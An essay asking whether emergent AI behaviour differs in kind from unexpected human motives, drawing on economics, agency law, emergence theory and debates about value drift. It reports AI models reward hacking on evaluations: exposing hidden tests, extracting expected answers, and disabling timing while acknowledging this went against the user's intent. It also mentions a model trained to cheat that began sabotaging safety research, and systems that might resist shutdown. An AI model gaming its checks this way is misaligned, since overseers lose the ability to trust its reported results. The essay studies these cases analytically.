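# Whether Emergent AI Behaviour Differs in Kind from Unexpected Human Motives

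## What the question asks

AI systems sometimes show abilities or pursue aims that their makers did not plan. People also surprise those who hire, raise or govern them. The dispute is whether these surprises are of the same kind, or whether the way AI systems are made creates a separate source of risk. The answer matters because societies have long used contracts, audits, law and upbringing to deal with unexpected human behaviour, and how far these tools can be applied to AI systems depends on how similar the surprises are.

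Two cases illustrate the comparison. In the first, the American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff from 1998 to sell ever more products to existing customers. The goals were unrealistic, and thousands of employees met them by fraud, which people inside the bank called "gaming". According to *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the Department of Justice's 2020 press release on the settlement, staff forged signatures to open accounts, created PINs for debit cards that customers had not authorised, moved customers' money into the unauthorised accounts, and altered contact details so that the customers would not find out.

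The other case is a machine's. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol through a suite of software tasks, to estimate how long a job (in human working time) the model can finish half the time. The model kept finding ways round the tasks. In one it packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests; in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR counts as cheating any gain in score that comes from bugs in the test environment or from strategies the task forbids, and it detected more of it here than in any public model it had run on the same setup. Marking the attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes pushed it past 270, and METR trusts neither figure. (METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve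 the text, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

What GPT-5.6 Sol did is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure that trainers or testers use without doing what they meant it to capture. The bank's employees were also reward hackers by that description. In both cases, a number stood in for a goal, there was pressure to raise the number, and a capable agent found an easier way to raise it.

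Both also seem to involve some understanding that the conduct is unwelcome. The forged signatures show this for the employees. For models, the best evidence comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which concerns an earlier OpenAI model, o3. Asked to write fast code for a graphics chip, o3 instead wrote a program that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. When METR then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

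Unlike a bank employee, who keeps a job by meeting the target, a model receives no reward for its score during METR's test. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that was rewarded in training and carried over. METR also paid human testers for high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in the way models do, though it notes that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions use them.

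### How a model comes by its abilities and motives

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a model learns from data instead of following written instructions, and that when it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller. Large models go through an enormous number of these adjustments.

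In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, a network learns to predict how a piece of text continues, using a vast body of mostly human writing. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of a longer post of the same name by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), points out that predicting a dialogue or a novel well requires simulating its characters. A pre-trained network can therefore continue a text in many voices, including unpleasant ones.

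Developers then shape the model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If the scorer checks only the result, training reinforces an undetected exploit as strongly as an honest solution.

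Developers choose the data, the scorer and the size of the network, and they get much of what they aim for; a model that practises programming does learn to program. But nobody enters an ability or an aim directly. Developers have to test for these afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Anthropic describes AI assistants as "grown", and gives the example that when its researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

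That example is a surprise about motives, which differs from a surprise about capabilities. An employer who learns that a clerk speaks fluent Portuguese has discovered a capability, but one who learns that the clerk has been forging signatures has discovered something about the clerk's motives, since the ability to sign another person's name was never in doubt. Claims that large models acquire abilities suddenly are about capabilities. The o3 case is mostly about motive, because its makers wanted it to understand software that well and the surprise was what it did with that understanding. Older cases of reward hacking were different. METR recalls an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that it was off course.

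"Motive" here means a lasting disposition to steer towards some outcome or kind of action. It implies nothing about feeling or consciousness, and whether a model has anything that deserves the word is disputed. Even this thin definition requires evidence that the disposition lasts. METR found that adding instructions not to cheat to one task made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with real research. The same model cheated in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, possibly because it could read the whole scoring program there. So the disposition persists in some settings and hardly appears in others, as is often said of people's motives too.

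### What "emergent" means

The idea of emergence is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), a physicist, accepted in his essay *More Is Different* that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had every fundamental law they needed.

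Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave the thought a definition. Take a system of small parts and a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation, which is to say by running the rule step by step. Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. That is the whole rule. Yet to learn whether one pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, will grow for ever, Bedau knew of no method except to let it run. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

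Strong emergence, in the account Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, also requires the whole to have a causal power over its parts that does not come from the powers of the parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little evidence that it is useful in science. Explaining language models does not seem to require it either, since every weight changes by a known arithmetical procedure.

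Training fits the weak definition fairly well. The rule is the procedure for adjusting weights, the outside conditions are the initial weights, the data and the scorer, and the large-scale feature is an ability or a disposition. Developers can find out what they will get by running the training. It is less certain that this is the only way, because a dependable regularity across smaller models would let them predict the result without running it. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes that the feature must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full record of the parts captures it. "This model cheats more when it can read the scoring program" would be such a description.

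People fit the definition too. Bedau gives the mind as one of his first examples of apparent emergence, and nobody has a formula that derives a person's character from genes and childhood. Emergent AI behaviour and unexpected human motives may well both be weakly emergent, and weak emergence alone cannot distinguish them.

Weak emergence also differs from surprise, which depends entirely on what people know. Bedau is firm that weak emergence does not, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to simulate the system. The R pentomino's behaviour is still emergent, for example, even though it surprises nobody who has looked up the outcome. In discussions of AI, "emergent" usually covers both ideas. It describes an ability or aim that appears in a trained system although nobody specified it and few or none predicted it, so whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends partly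 on what forecasters expected.

"Unexpected" always means unexpected by somebody, at some level of detail. According to the Department of Justice, the top managers of Wells Fargo's branch division knew about the gaming as early as 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". The division's leaders played it down to the board as the misconduct of individuals. The gaming may have surprised the board, but the managers below it had no reason to be surprised. GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case. METR had written about cheating models a year earlier and already had a standard method for scoring their attempts, so it expected cheating in general, but it could hardly have listed the particular exploits beforehand.

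### Degree and kind

The philosopher Mortimer Adler drew a useful distinction between differing in degree and differing in kind in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about people and other animals, and restated it later in *Intellect* (reprinted 2020). Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates have none.

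Adler calls some differences in kind "superficial". They result from a difference of degree that has crossed a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees", a phrase from his 1967 book that Economos (1968) quotes in *Identity and "The Difference"*. Ice, water and steam are the standard example. One can walk on ice and swim in water, but the molecules are the same and only their motion varies. The word "superficial" is a little unfortunate, because it describes how the difference is explained, and a superficial difference can still be important.

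A difference in kind is radical when no underlying difference of degree explains it. Adler hesitated to offer examples from nature below the human level because he expected someone to find an underlying difference of degree. His one candidate was conceptual thought. A child can learn what a kindergarten is from a description before seeing one, and Adler held that no chimpanzee has ever learned a word that way or ever will. Even this difference would be radical only if the size and complexity of the human brain could not explain it. Economos notes that Adler named a test that would refute him, a machine able to converse as plausibly as a person. Such a machine is a less remote prospect now than it was in 1967.

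Economos also argues that claiming a radical difference in some property means claiming that the property is emergent in a sense that thresholds cannot explain. This is close to the strong emergence that Bedau distrusts, and anyone who calls AI motives radically new has to defend it. A superficial difference in kind is much easier to defend and may be enough for the purposes of risk. But the difference may be only apparent. The 1967 book describes cases where two things seem different in kind because they lie far apart on one scale and nobody has seen anything in between. People and language models could easily look different in kind for this reason.

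Economos mainly objects that the notion of a difference in kind is weaker than it sounds. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and unless we restrict which properties count, everything differs radically from everything else just by being itself. So we can't say whether emergent AI behaviour differs in kind from unexpected human motives until we specify in what respect they are supposed to differ. Three respects matter here, and the answer can be different for each.

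- Origin. Where does the unexpected motive come from? The bank's employees arrived with wants of their own, and the sales goals turned those wants towards fraud. A network has no wants before training begins, so whatever disposition to cheat it ends up with must come from the text it learned from, from the reinforcement, or from both.
- Foreseeability. Could a competent observer have predicted the motive, how early, and how exactly? A manager may foresee that impossible targets will produce fraud without knowing who will forge what. It is an open matter whether AI developers stand in the same position or a worse one.
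- Consequence. What can the surprise lead to? The fraud at Wells Fargo ran for well over a decade and took thousands of separate people to carry out, whereas one trained model can run as many copies. Yet in 2025 METR judged the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because it was easy to spot, and worried more that training might come to reward concealment.

There are four positions on these questions. The first is that an AI system with unexpected aims is a new instance of an old problem, that of getting someone who acts for you, and knows things you do not, to serve your interests. The second is that unpredictable values cannot be what sets AI apart, because human values also drift and diverge, both between generations and within a single life. The third, which opposes the first two, is that training, scale and opacity give AI systems motives of a kind for which human experience is a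 poor guide. The fourth rejects the comparison. According to this position, AI systems have no motives, and what looks like a motive is a pattern in their output that people interpret as they would interpret each other.

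## The case that this is the old problem of delegating to others

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to another person, called the agent. The two seldom want exactly the same thing, and the agent usually knows more about the work, including how much effort went into it. This principal-agent problem arises with lawyers, car mechanics and bank staff. The economist Robin Hanson argues that it arises in much the same form with AI systems. If he is right, an AI system with an unplanned aim is about as strange as an employee with a private agenda.

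### Hanson's argument

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected an AI catastrophe to develop slowly, and doubted that it would begin with a malicious machine taking everyone by surprise. Machine learning does best at goals that people can measure quickly, and he thought it would widen the gap between those goals and the ones people care about. His examples include reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime, and making someone richer on paper instead of giving them more control over resources. He also feared patterns of behaviour that seek influence, which he compared partly to human cases such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. An influence-seeking system would game whatever standard people applied to it. Eventually many automated systems might fail together, leaving people unable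 to recover.

Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), treats this as a wild prediction about agency problems. Any agent that uses real resources costs its principal something. It can also earn an "agency rent", or pay beyond the cost of its work, when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does. Agency failure, where the principal gets less of what they wanted, can occur even without a rent.

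Hanson thinks these losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose an agent produces 100 for its principal, and 10 of that is lost to rents and failures. Doubling the activity produces 200 and loses 20, so the principal keeps 180 instead of 90. For Christiano to be right, as Hanson reads him, the losses would have to outgrow the gains so much that capable AI left people catastrophically worse off.

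Hanson lists the things economists know make delegation harder, and intelligence is not among them: hidden information and hidden actions, noisy measures of results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate (where copies of one AI model may well differ from a staff of strangers). Economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and the rents and failures they derive are still modest. If agents of unlimited intelligence do so little harm in theory, it is hard to see why somewhat cleverer real agents should ruin us.

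Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects the child would be worse off choosing from duller advisers, and he finds it even less obvious that the cleverest possible advisers would leave the child as badly off as possible. He allows that something special about AI might justify Christiano's fear. But Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and he thinks anyone who says AI is an exception has to make the case. He added in 2019 that it was too early to work on the problem without knowing the details of powerful AI, much as it would have been too early to worry about cars in the year 1000. That point has lost much of its force now that companies sell AI systems that act on a customer's behalf.

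Hanson's argument is attractive partly because it does not require AI motives to resemble human ones. Economists model agency without specifying where the agent's wants come from. The principal needs to know only that the agent wants something different from what the principal wants and will respond to the terms offered. A motive produced by reinforcement learning would then be as manageable as one formed in childhood.

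### A worked example

A small calculation shows where the modest rents come from. A principal hires an agent for a project that succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works hard and 0.5 otherwise. Hard work costs the agent 10. The principal can see only success or failure, not effort, so she offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. Pay cannot be negative. The agent cares only about expected pay minus the cost of effort, and would earn nothing elsewhere.

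Working hard is worth 0.9*b* − 10 to the agent, and slacking is worth 0.5*b*. Hard work is at least as good when 0.4*b* is at least 10, so the bonus must be at least 25. At that bonus, the agent's expected pay is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Subtracting 10 for the effort leaves the agent 12.5 better off than with no job. This 12.5 is the agency rent. The principal cannot avoid paying it, because the agent could also expect 12.5 from slacking and would slack if hard work were worth less.

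The example depends heavily on the rule against negative pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a standard result in which an agent who is indifferent to risk and has enough money can in effect buy the project by paying the principal a lump sum and keeping the returns. In the example, an entry fee of 12.5 would let the principal recover the whole rent without changing the agent's incentive to work. Most employees could not or would not pay such a fee.

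The same numbers also illustrate agency failure. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs 10, so it is worthwhile if the principal values success at more than 25. But the principal must pay 22.5 to get that effort, which makes sense only if success is worth at least 56.25. Between those two values, it is reasonable for the principal to accept an agent who makes no effort, and everyone loses the benefit that effort would have brought.

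If the agent is more capable, so that the same hard work costs the agent only 4, the necessary bonus falls to 10, the expected pay to 9 and the rent to 5. The principal pays less than half as much for the same result, as Hanson would expect of the monarch with clever advisers.

However, capable agents may also have more options. If the agent can fake success with certainty at a cost of 2, and honest effort again costs 10, then with a bonus of 25 and no checks, faking is worth 23 to the agent and honest work 12.5. The agent therefore fakes, and the principal pays 25 every time and gets nothing. If the principal checks, catches a fraction *q* of the fakes and withholds the bonus for those, faking is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 2, and honest work is worth more only if *q* is above 0.42.

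If the checks are worse than that, the principal can try a larger bonus. Honest work pays when 0.9*b* − 10 is at least (1 − *q*)*b* − 2, so *b* must be at least 8 / (*q* − 0.1).

| Share of fakes that checks catch | Smallest bonus that makes honest work pay | Expected pay | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% or more | 25 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| 20% | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| 10% or less | no bonus is large enough | – | – |

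The last row arises because honest work fails a tenth of the time. A faker who escapes detection nine times out of ten therefore collects the bonus at least as often as an honest worker, and with less effort. A punishment beyond the lost bonus would help. If an agent caught faking also lost something worth 25, such as a job or a reputation, checks that caught 21% of fakes would be enough to make the original bonus work.

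So the modest rent depends on somebody checking the results, whether the agent is a person or an AI. Wells Fargo paid for sales it had not properly verified, and some of them were forged. For a network in training, the score serves as the bonus. If neither honest work nor faking is a burden to the network, no rent is needed. But on this simplified picture, honest work scores higher than faking only if the checks catch more than 10% of the fakes.

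### What the economists' models leave out

Critics of Hanson's argument have mostly challenged the assumptions behind the modest rents. One assumption is that contracts are enforceable. Economists usually study delegation in places where a cheated principal can turn to working courts, but kings have not always had that recourse. Two child kings, for example, had capable agents but nobody to hold those agents to their terms. Edward V of England came to the throne at twelve, in 1483. Within three months his uncle and official Protector had taken the crown as Richard III, and Edward probably died soon after. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

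The examples do not establish that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous. They include only children who lost their thrones, and advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. Testing the claim would require knowing whether children lost their thrones more often than adults did. But the examples do show that clever advisers are safest under strong institutions, and it is uncertain whether institutions could restrain very capable AI systems. People might stop using AI systems they could not hold to their terms, but only if they noticed the problem in time and competition allowed them to stop.

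In these models, the principal also usually knows everything the agent can do. In the example above, a principal who had never thought of faking would set the bonus at 25, see only successes and be satisfied. Nothing in the first calculation would alert them to the problem. Economists have built a few models in which the principal is unaware of some of the agent's options. In one, an employer does not know that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that harm the employer's future, and the worker gains while the employer loses. That result is predictable from the set-up. People disagree about whether those in charge of AI will overlook a catastrophic option, and such a model cannot settle the question because the principal's unawareness is one of its assumptions.

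Assuming perfect rationality causes a further difficulty, because it removes the gap in intelligence that is in dispute. If principal and agent both reason perfectly, nobody can use the model to find out what a wider gap would do. Hanson is right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, but they could not have found this with these models even if it were true. Economists rarely model a principal who reasons less well than the agent. When they do study an uneven match, the principal is more often a firm that exploits an individual's mistakes.

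Hanson's point about rents could be correct without ruling out the outcome Christiano feared, which may not require unusual rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, gain influence that way, and use it later to do damage. A bodyguard who finances a coup with his saved wages has not been overpaid, and a model of his wages does not cover the coup. However, AI systems would need some way to keep what they gained, and competition between cheap copies might leave them little to keep.

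Hanson regards this kind of criticism as a standard way to avoid a literature. Every theory rests on assumptions that people can call unproven, and economists will never have examined every combination of assumptions. A comment under Hanson's post calls such replies "generic excuses". If the principal's ignorance matters more with AI than with people, somebody should be able to build a model in which it does, and economists would have reason to be interested.

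This is a fair answer to someone who says only that the models are unrealistic, but it is weaker against someone who names an assumption and shows what happens without it. In the worked example, one additional option and poor checks raised the rent from 12.5 to 62, or left no workable bonus, though the agent was as rational as before. The same result holds for a human agent, so it undermines Hanson's confidence that losses stay modest but does not show that AI is a special case. Showing that would require evidence that the options of AI systems are harder to list than those of people, or that their results are harder to check.

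### Gaps in the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept the comparison with human agents and draw a less comforting lesson from it. A perfect contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because people fail to think of some circumstances, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out terms that a court could not verify. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that are rotten.

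In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule that scores each action. It has gaps for much the same reasons as a contract does, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this account, economists would expect some gap to exist and some agent to find it, so when an AI system exploits one, only the details are surprising.

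Some of what economists know about gaps between what is rewarded and what is wanted also applies to AI. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend time on test preparation that they could have spent on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. In a 1991 paper that discusses this example, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better. Other economists made a similar point about garages that pay mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to invent faults. For AI, the lesson would be to reward the measurable part of a task less strongly when the unmeasurable part matters. A developer might reward a self-driving car a little less for speed, so that the rewards for considerate driving have some effect.

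The comparison fails because people handle what a contract omits differently from robots. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A person paid by the box and told nothing about vases would walk around it, because the written terms were never the whole agreement. A person who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose their job or reputation, and will probably feel guilty or stupid. Both parties knew when they made the deal that law and custom would supply the missing terms.

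Adding a rule against breaking vases would not help much. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. The human worker can predict which actions a community would condemn and has a reason to avoid them. Children between two and three already understand that a rule can apply in one context and not another, and very young children will object, unprompted, when someone breaks the rules of a game they have only just learned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will need to draw on the same outside norms. A system would have to predict the community's judgement and count disapproval against an action.

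They wrote this in 2018, before language models were trained on so much human writing. A model can now meet one of the two requirements without the other. OpenAI's o3 could recognise that its cheating went against the user's wishes, but it cheated anyway. In this it resembles the Wells Fargo employee with a forged signature more than the robot with the vase, which supports the view that the problem is an old one. But a bank can normally rely on most of its staff to feel some shame and to fear for their jobs, whereas developers have to train the equivalent into a model, using a score that is itself incomplete.

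Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise another apparent difference but largely discount it. A human agent arrives with their own interests, whereas an AI system's designer sets its goal, so designer and system should be on the same side from the start. But once the reward function differs from what people really want, a system pursuing the reward conflicts with a person pursuing the real aim, much as an employee can conflict with an employer. This can happen even if nobody gave the system selfish interests.

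### Where agency law fits and where its remedies fail

Lawyers have dealt with unreliable agents for even longer than economists have. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies their doctrines to AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not claim that courts should apply it directly. Under the leading American summary of the law, from 2006, computer programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them, not agents.

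Agency law describes the problem well. Kolt takes an instruction that the technologist Mustafa Suleyman once proposed as a test for AI: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the system may use or what it may tell customers. Human agents receive vague instructions like this all the time, and the law requires them to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. They must also disclose important facts, be loyal, and, with few exceptions, not hand the work to someone else without consent. Each of these duties addresses something that can go wrong with an AI agent, but some are difficult to apply to one. For instance, an agent must disclose what it knows, and researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system knows.

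Loyalty is a complicated case. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them have commercial interests, and an agent could put those ahead of the user's without being selfish. An agent's earlier training may also conflict with what the user wants. In a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, summarized in a comment under Hanson's post, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for, and GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. The study covers only old models and a single task, but a person can also hire a human agent who already has commitments to somebody else, and the law of agency covers that situation extensively.

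Kolt thinks the usual remedies transfer much less well, and each one he examines corresponds to a number in the worked example. Incentives, which correspond to the bonus, work on people because people want money. An AI agent doesn't want money unless someone makes it want money, and that could be self-defeating. As the philosopher Matthew Oliver has observed, a program that cared about its own resources would have the same conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, which a bonus can't fix. Incompetence explains why a customer service system misstates a company's policy, but it doesn't explain o3's cheating.

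The catch rate depends on how well people can monitor AI agents. The agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and their actions may be hard to interpret. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to supervise a system built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, though they might fail in the same ways. But Kolt also sees advantages, since AI agents can keep detailed records of everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. Whether AI raises or lowers the catch rate overall is therefore an empirical question, and Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

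Enforcement means penalising an agent that misbehaves. A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, whose reputation will also suffer. AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or a good name, so fines and prison would not deter them. The principal can still switch the system off, but this may be expensive if important work depends on it, and Kolt cites research on systems that might resist. Training an AI agent to value its freedom, so that the threat of losing it would deter misbehaviour, would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

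Defenders of the old-problem view can reply that corporations, like AI agents, feel no shame and cannot go to prison. Societies control corporations partly through the people who work in them, who can feel shame and be imprisoned. The law could likewise penalize the companies that build and operate AI agents, and Kolt wants clear rules on how to divide liability among these companies and their users. The company would then be the agent deterred by fines and bad publicity, and the problem would again be one of ordinary delegation. A developer can also retrain the offending system, a remedy no employer has ever had. The value of that remedy depends on whether retraining removes the unwanted disposition or teaches the system to hide it.

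## The case that human values also drift and diverge

Hanson's second argument is about values instead of contracts. Suppose nobody can predict what AI systems will eventually want, and we have some reason to think we would dislike it. Hanson believes this is just as true of our human descendants. If he is right, unpredictable values are a poor reason to put AI in a category of its own.

### Why Hanson expects our descendants to seem strange

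Hanson puts the argument most briefly in a blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). Anthropologists have shown that people are culturally very plastic. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century, so our descendants will soon differ greatly from us in values, beliefs and behaviour. AI researchers would call them "unaligned", meaning that they don't want what we want. If the change is fast enough, some of us will live to come into conflict with them, and they will be stronger.

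Plasticity and past change make it likely that people will seem strange to us eventually. "Soon" depends on the acceleration, which is a forecast, and it is hard to imagine a fiftyfold acceleration without AI. (Hanson can imagine one. He has long argued that computer emulations of human brains could transform the economy, and he regards such emulations as far more human than other AI.)

In 2023 Hanson also recorded a series of conversations about AI risk, many of them with people who disagreed with him. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three of them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, and warns that his versions are not quotations. Hanson says people in the ancient world would have been upset that we have stopped worshipping their gods, talk back to authority, and care more about romance and less about devotion to family. He thinks values mostly follow circumstances. Foragers who became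 farmers acquired values that suited farming. Now that wealth has eased the pressure to keep those values, their descendants have partly returned to forager values, accepting hierarchy at work but preferring democracy, travel and art outside it.

In his later summary, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson says reason played only a modest part in these changes. This matters because if people had reached their present values by argument, we could hope that future people would do the same, and that we would agree with them if we heard their arguments. We have no such assurance about values that changed because the economy did.

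Hanson expects AI systems, on the other hand, to start out fairly close to us. His Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) argues that designers and markets will make them think and act roughly as people do, because they have to fit into roles that people fill now. He grants that the match won't be exact, and that AI systems may behave oddly in unusual situations or deceive when they can get away with it. But he notes that people do this too, which is why we test them and watch them more closely when circumstances change quickly. In the conversations he compares the process to raising children. Adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, the children rebel where they can, and eventually they mostly do share them. Customers would put similar pressure on AI products.

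His case doesn't require a close match, because he doesn't think peace among people depends mainly on shared values. Working adults could kill the retired and take their property. He thinks they are stopped mainly by the threat of punishment and disapproval, and by the fear that anyone who joins the first such seizure may be the target of the next.

If human descendants will be strange and early AI systems familiar, strangeness can't explain why people fear AI more. Hanson attributes the fear to "othering", which means treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it seems dangerously different, and to an ordinary fear of change. He cites as evidence that people who side strongly with humans against AI also tend to think that human values change slowly and within the limits of some human core, that goodwill keeps the peace among people, and that AI systems will be selfish and deceptive.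 He thinks this pattern would be puzzling unless partiality explained it.

This isn't very puzzling, because someone who believes that AI minds will probably be alien could arrive at several of the other beliefs without prejudice. Hanson himself allows that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it, and a prejudiced person can still be right about a danger.

### Core values and biology

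Katja Grace, an AI researcher, told Hanson that the values which change a lot may be instrumental ones, which people hold for the sake of something else, while core values such as experiencing happiness may have changed little. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and he doubted that anyone can tell which values are core. Grace was worried about AI systems that just want profit. When Hanson pointed out that people want profit too, she said that they really want to be liked. But people don't know whether they want money for the sake of being liked or the reverse, and if we can't sort our own motives, we will have trouble judging whether an AI system acts for the right reasons.

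Hanson's example of music shows why it is hard to settle how much human values have changed. A person might accept the loss of a favourite song as long as hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop as long as music survives, and even the loss of music as long as people still enjoy something complex that rewards skill. Human values have barely changed in thousands of years when described abstractly enough, but a more detailed description shows changes within living memory. Hanson finds no principle for choosing how abstract the description should be.

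Grace may not need a theory of core values, because people can recognise a terrible outcome without one, just as they can recognise spoiled food without a theory of taste. She said that if all that happened in some future world was that a number in a ledger got bigger, she would be fairly sure that world lacked what she cares about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that is.

She also suggested that biology might limit what humans can value, while an AI system could have any values at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and expects it to destroy everything of value, developed this point. He thinks an average ancient Greek would recover from the shock of our world and eventually approve of most of it, including the end of slavery. In his view, people worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons and would stop once those reasons had gone. Mowshowitz would even be mostly content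 with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and held the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this tolerance to features of physical, biological humans, and sees no reason to extend it to whatever else might fill the galaxy.

This has some merit, since people in every past culture got hungry, raised children and needed each other's help. But Mowshowitz is a product of some of the cultures he is judging, so his approval of them is not surprising. Human biology also limits people only as long as they keep it, and Hanson expects genetic engineering and mind-reading to provide new ways of changing human values. He thinks that even a world of emulated human minds would become strange, with no obvious limit.

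Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought Plato might need about ten years to feel at home in the modern world. Hanson replied that many people would say this is because Plato was human. He suggested that minds in one region of the space of possible minds might have values that converge with experience, while the values of minds in another region wander. If so, it matters which region AI systems start in. Hanson assumes that they start near us because we make them. That is an empirical claim about training, and the evidence on the human-like characters that models learn from text is relevant to it.

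Aaronson's own concern was speed. People can accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very different, but not something like an alien invasion, partly because they would have little chance to influence what replaced them. Lantz similarly suggests that people who fear AI are worried about catastrophes, not drift. This seems to me the best short answer to Hanson's title, since a person may accept that values will change over the next thousand years and still object to being killed.

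### Why drift might call for more care

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. On this reading, Hanson holds that both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

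The dispute depends on whether those beliefs are false, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not shown that they are. Hanson expects developers to train AI systems to fit the human economy, and he infers too quickly that the systems will therefore have values like ours. A worker can fit a job without caring about its purpose. The comparison with children doesn't justify the inference, because children already have some dispositions when the pressure begins, as their early objections to rule-breaking suggest. The two sides also dispute whether training gives a network anything equivalent.

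Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws would keep protecting people if AI systems held most of the hard power. Hanson himself expects AI systems to dominate the economy eventually. He can reply that AI systems would need property rights among themselves and would hesitate to set a precedent for robbery. But conquerors have often kept property secure among themselves while taking everyone else's. In the conversation with Aaronson, Hanson said that someone moving to a foreign country should ask whether it has stable laws, not whether its people share their values. Aaronson answered that a Jewish person considering a return to Europe in the 1930s might have found the laws acceptable but would have needed to look at the culture as well, because laws and culture change together.

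Carlsmith then supposes Hanson is right that, without AI, human values would drift until our descendants' world was worthless to us, even after we had fully understood it and thought it over. If we care about the future, this is a reason to worry about human descendants as well as AI, and to take more care over the values of both, rather than to worry less about AI.

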